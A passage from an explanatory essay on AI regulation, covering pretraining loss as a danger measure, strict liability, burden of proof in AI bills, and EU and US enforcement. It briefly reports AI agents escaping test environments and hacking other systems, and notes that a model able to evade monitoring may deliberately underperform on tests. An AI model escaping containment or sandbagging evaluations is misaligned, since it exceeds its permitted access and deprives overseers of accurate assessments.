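Kaplan also objects that companies could easily cheat, because changes to training can make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. If the official test text were computer code, for example, a company could save most of its code for a later stage of training.

He also worries that a safety cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

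In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called loss highly useful despite similar weaknesses. He noted that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and complained that Anthropic had named no concrete alternative. In a post four days later, Kaplan proposed tracking loss together with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators with access to the companies' internal work would take part.

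His measures are closer to what lawmakers care about, but they are harder to write into a statute, because capability tests go out of date and a model that can evade monitoring may deliberately do badly on a test. Loss can be measured during pretraining, before there is a finished model to test. It would work better as an early warning than as a limit. For example, a law could require a company to tell regulators when its loss falls below a certain value.

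### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts had a definition of dangerous activities long before language models existed. In tort law, which lets injured people sue those who harmed them, a victim usually has to show negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The victim doesn't have to show this if the activity was "abnormally dangerous", a rule called strict liability. The standard example is blasting with explosives, where a demolition firm that damages a neighbour's house has to pay even if it took reasonable care.

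The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of case law that many courts consult, treats an activity as abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions. It must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Blasting can therefore qualify while driving does not, although driving kills far more people. Unlike the statutes above, this test defines danger by the risk that remains after reasonable care.

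AI development may not leave a highly significant risk once developers take reasonable care. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a company whose toxic chemical had leaked from a railway car near Chicago, because careful handling could have prevented the leak. Anthropic's security-test incidents resemble that case because cutting off internet access would probably have prevented them. Negligence law could therefore deal with them. Strict liability would fit much better if a model helped a terrorist despite the best filters anyone could build.

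Whether AI is in common use depends on how a court describes the activity. Many people use chatbots, but only a few companies train frontier models. The small number of companies may not be enough to make the activity uncommon. Few companies transmit electricity, but the *Restatement* counts this as common because the wires reach nearly every home, and a court might well decide the same about general-purpose AI. A court could more easily call a narrower activity uncommon, such as letting an AI agent with strong hacking skills and no safety training work on an internet-connected network, or publishing the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

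So AI development as a whole fits the category badly, though some activities within it may fit well. The category also covers only physical harm to people and property, so a million customers who lost their savings to a fraudulent chatbot would need a different legal claim.

Strict liability would mostly change decisions about whether to release a model. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of physical damage, so the expected harm is $10 million. A better filter would prevent the damage but would cost $20 million. A court would probably not find the company careless for not using it, so under negligence the victims would get nothing. Under strict liability the company would have to pay them. It still wouldn't buy the filter, because $20 million is more than the $10 million it expects to pay. But if the model would earn only $8 million before liability, the company would do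 better not to release it.

This works only if the company can pay. A firm worth $50 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage goes bankrupt after covering a twentieth of it, so the worst outcomes would have too little influence on its decision. Compulsory insurance could help, but no insurer can cover a trillion dollars either. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which is difficult when a criminal used several models and left few records.

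### Who has to prove what

Every rule about dangerous AI also needs to specify what happens when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous. Since 2025, companies have faced this uncertainty about whether their models could help someone make biological weapons.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

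A licensing rule would instead require the developer to show that its model was safe enough before selling it, as a drug company does with a new medicine. Existing laws fall between the two.

| Rule | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The developer shows that the model is safe enough | The model stays off the market |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 operations, the developer shows that the model poses no systemic risk, or accepts extra duties | The developer sells the model under those duties |
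| SB 53 | The developer publishes its assessment and the state can check it | The developer sells the model |
| Anthropic's draft | The government shows an imminent catastrophic risk | The developer sells the model |
| Negligence | The victim shows carelessness and that it caused the harm | The victim gets nothing |
| Strict liability | The victim shows that the activity caused the harm | The victim gets nothing |

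GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later laws, because acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave people unprotected.

Which side should bear the burden depends on how costly each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the chance that a model nobody can clear is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous one and *D* the loss from withholding a harmless one. Withholding the model is better if

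p × H > (1 − p) × D.

With *p* at 20%, the harm has to be more than four times the loss. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, the harm could easily be thousands of times the loss, which favours licensing. For a model that might make phishing emails slightly more convincing, the harm could be less than the loss, and the government should have to make its case.

The word "imminent" makes the standard in Anthropic's draft very hard to meet. A model that could help a group build a weapon over two years might pose a grave risk without posing an imminent one. The developer also has most of the evidence, including test results and records of how customers use the model, and the government would have to obtain it to prove its case. A court order might come too late for an open-weight model, because people may already have downloaded copies.

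There is a reasonable argument for the draft's placing the burden of proof on the government when it wants to block a model. Blocking a product is a severe measure, and officials who can refuse licences could favour well-connected companies or delay useful models for years. But Anthropic's position is odd because its own policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained each danger.

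### Enforcement in Europe and an accord in Washington

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

The first big cases may concern models that had not yet reached the market. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they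 are right, a model that broke into another company's computers during a test could fall outside the law because it was not yet on the market.

The American federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Sam Altman of OpenAI has linked the accord to the debate about loss. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, he said that a discussion of perplexity could further the goals the companies agreed to. If the companies did adopt a limit on loss through the accord, it would be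 voluntary, so a company that crossed it would not be breaking the law.
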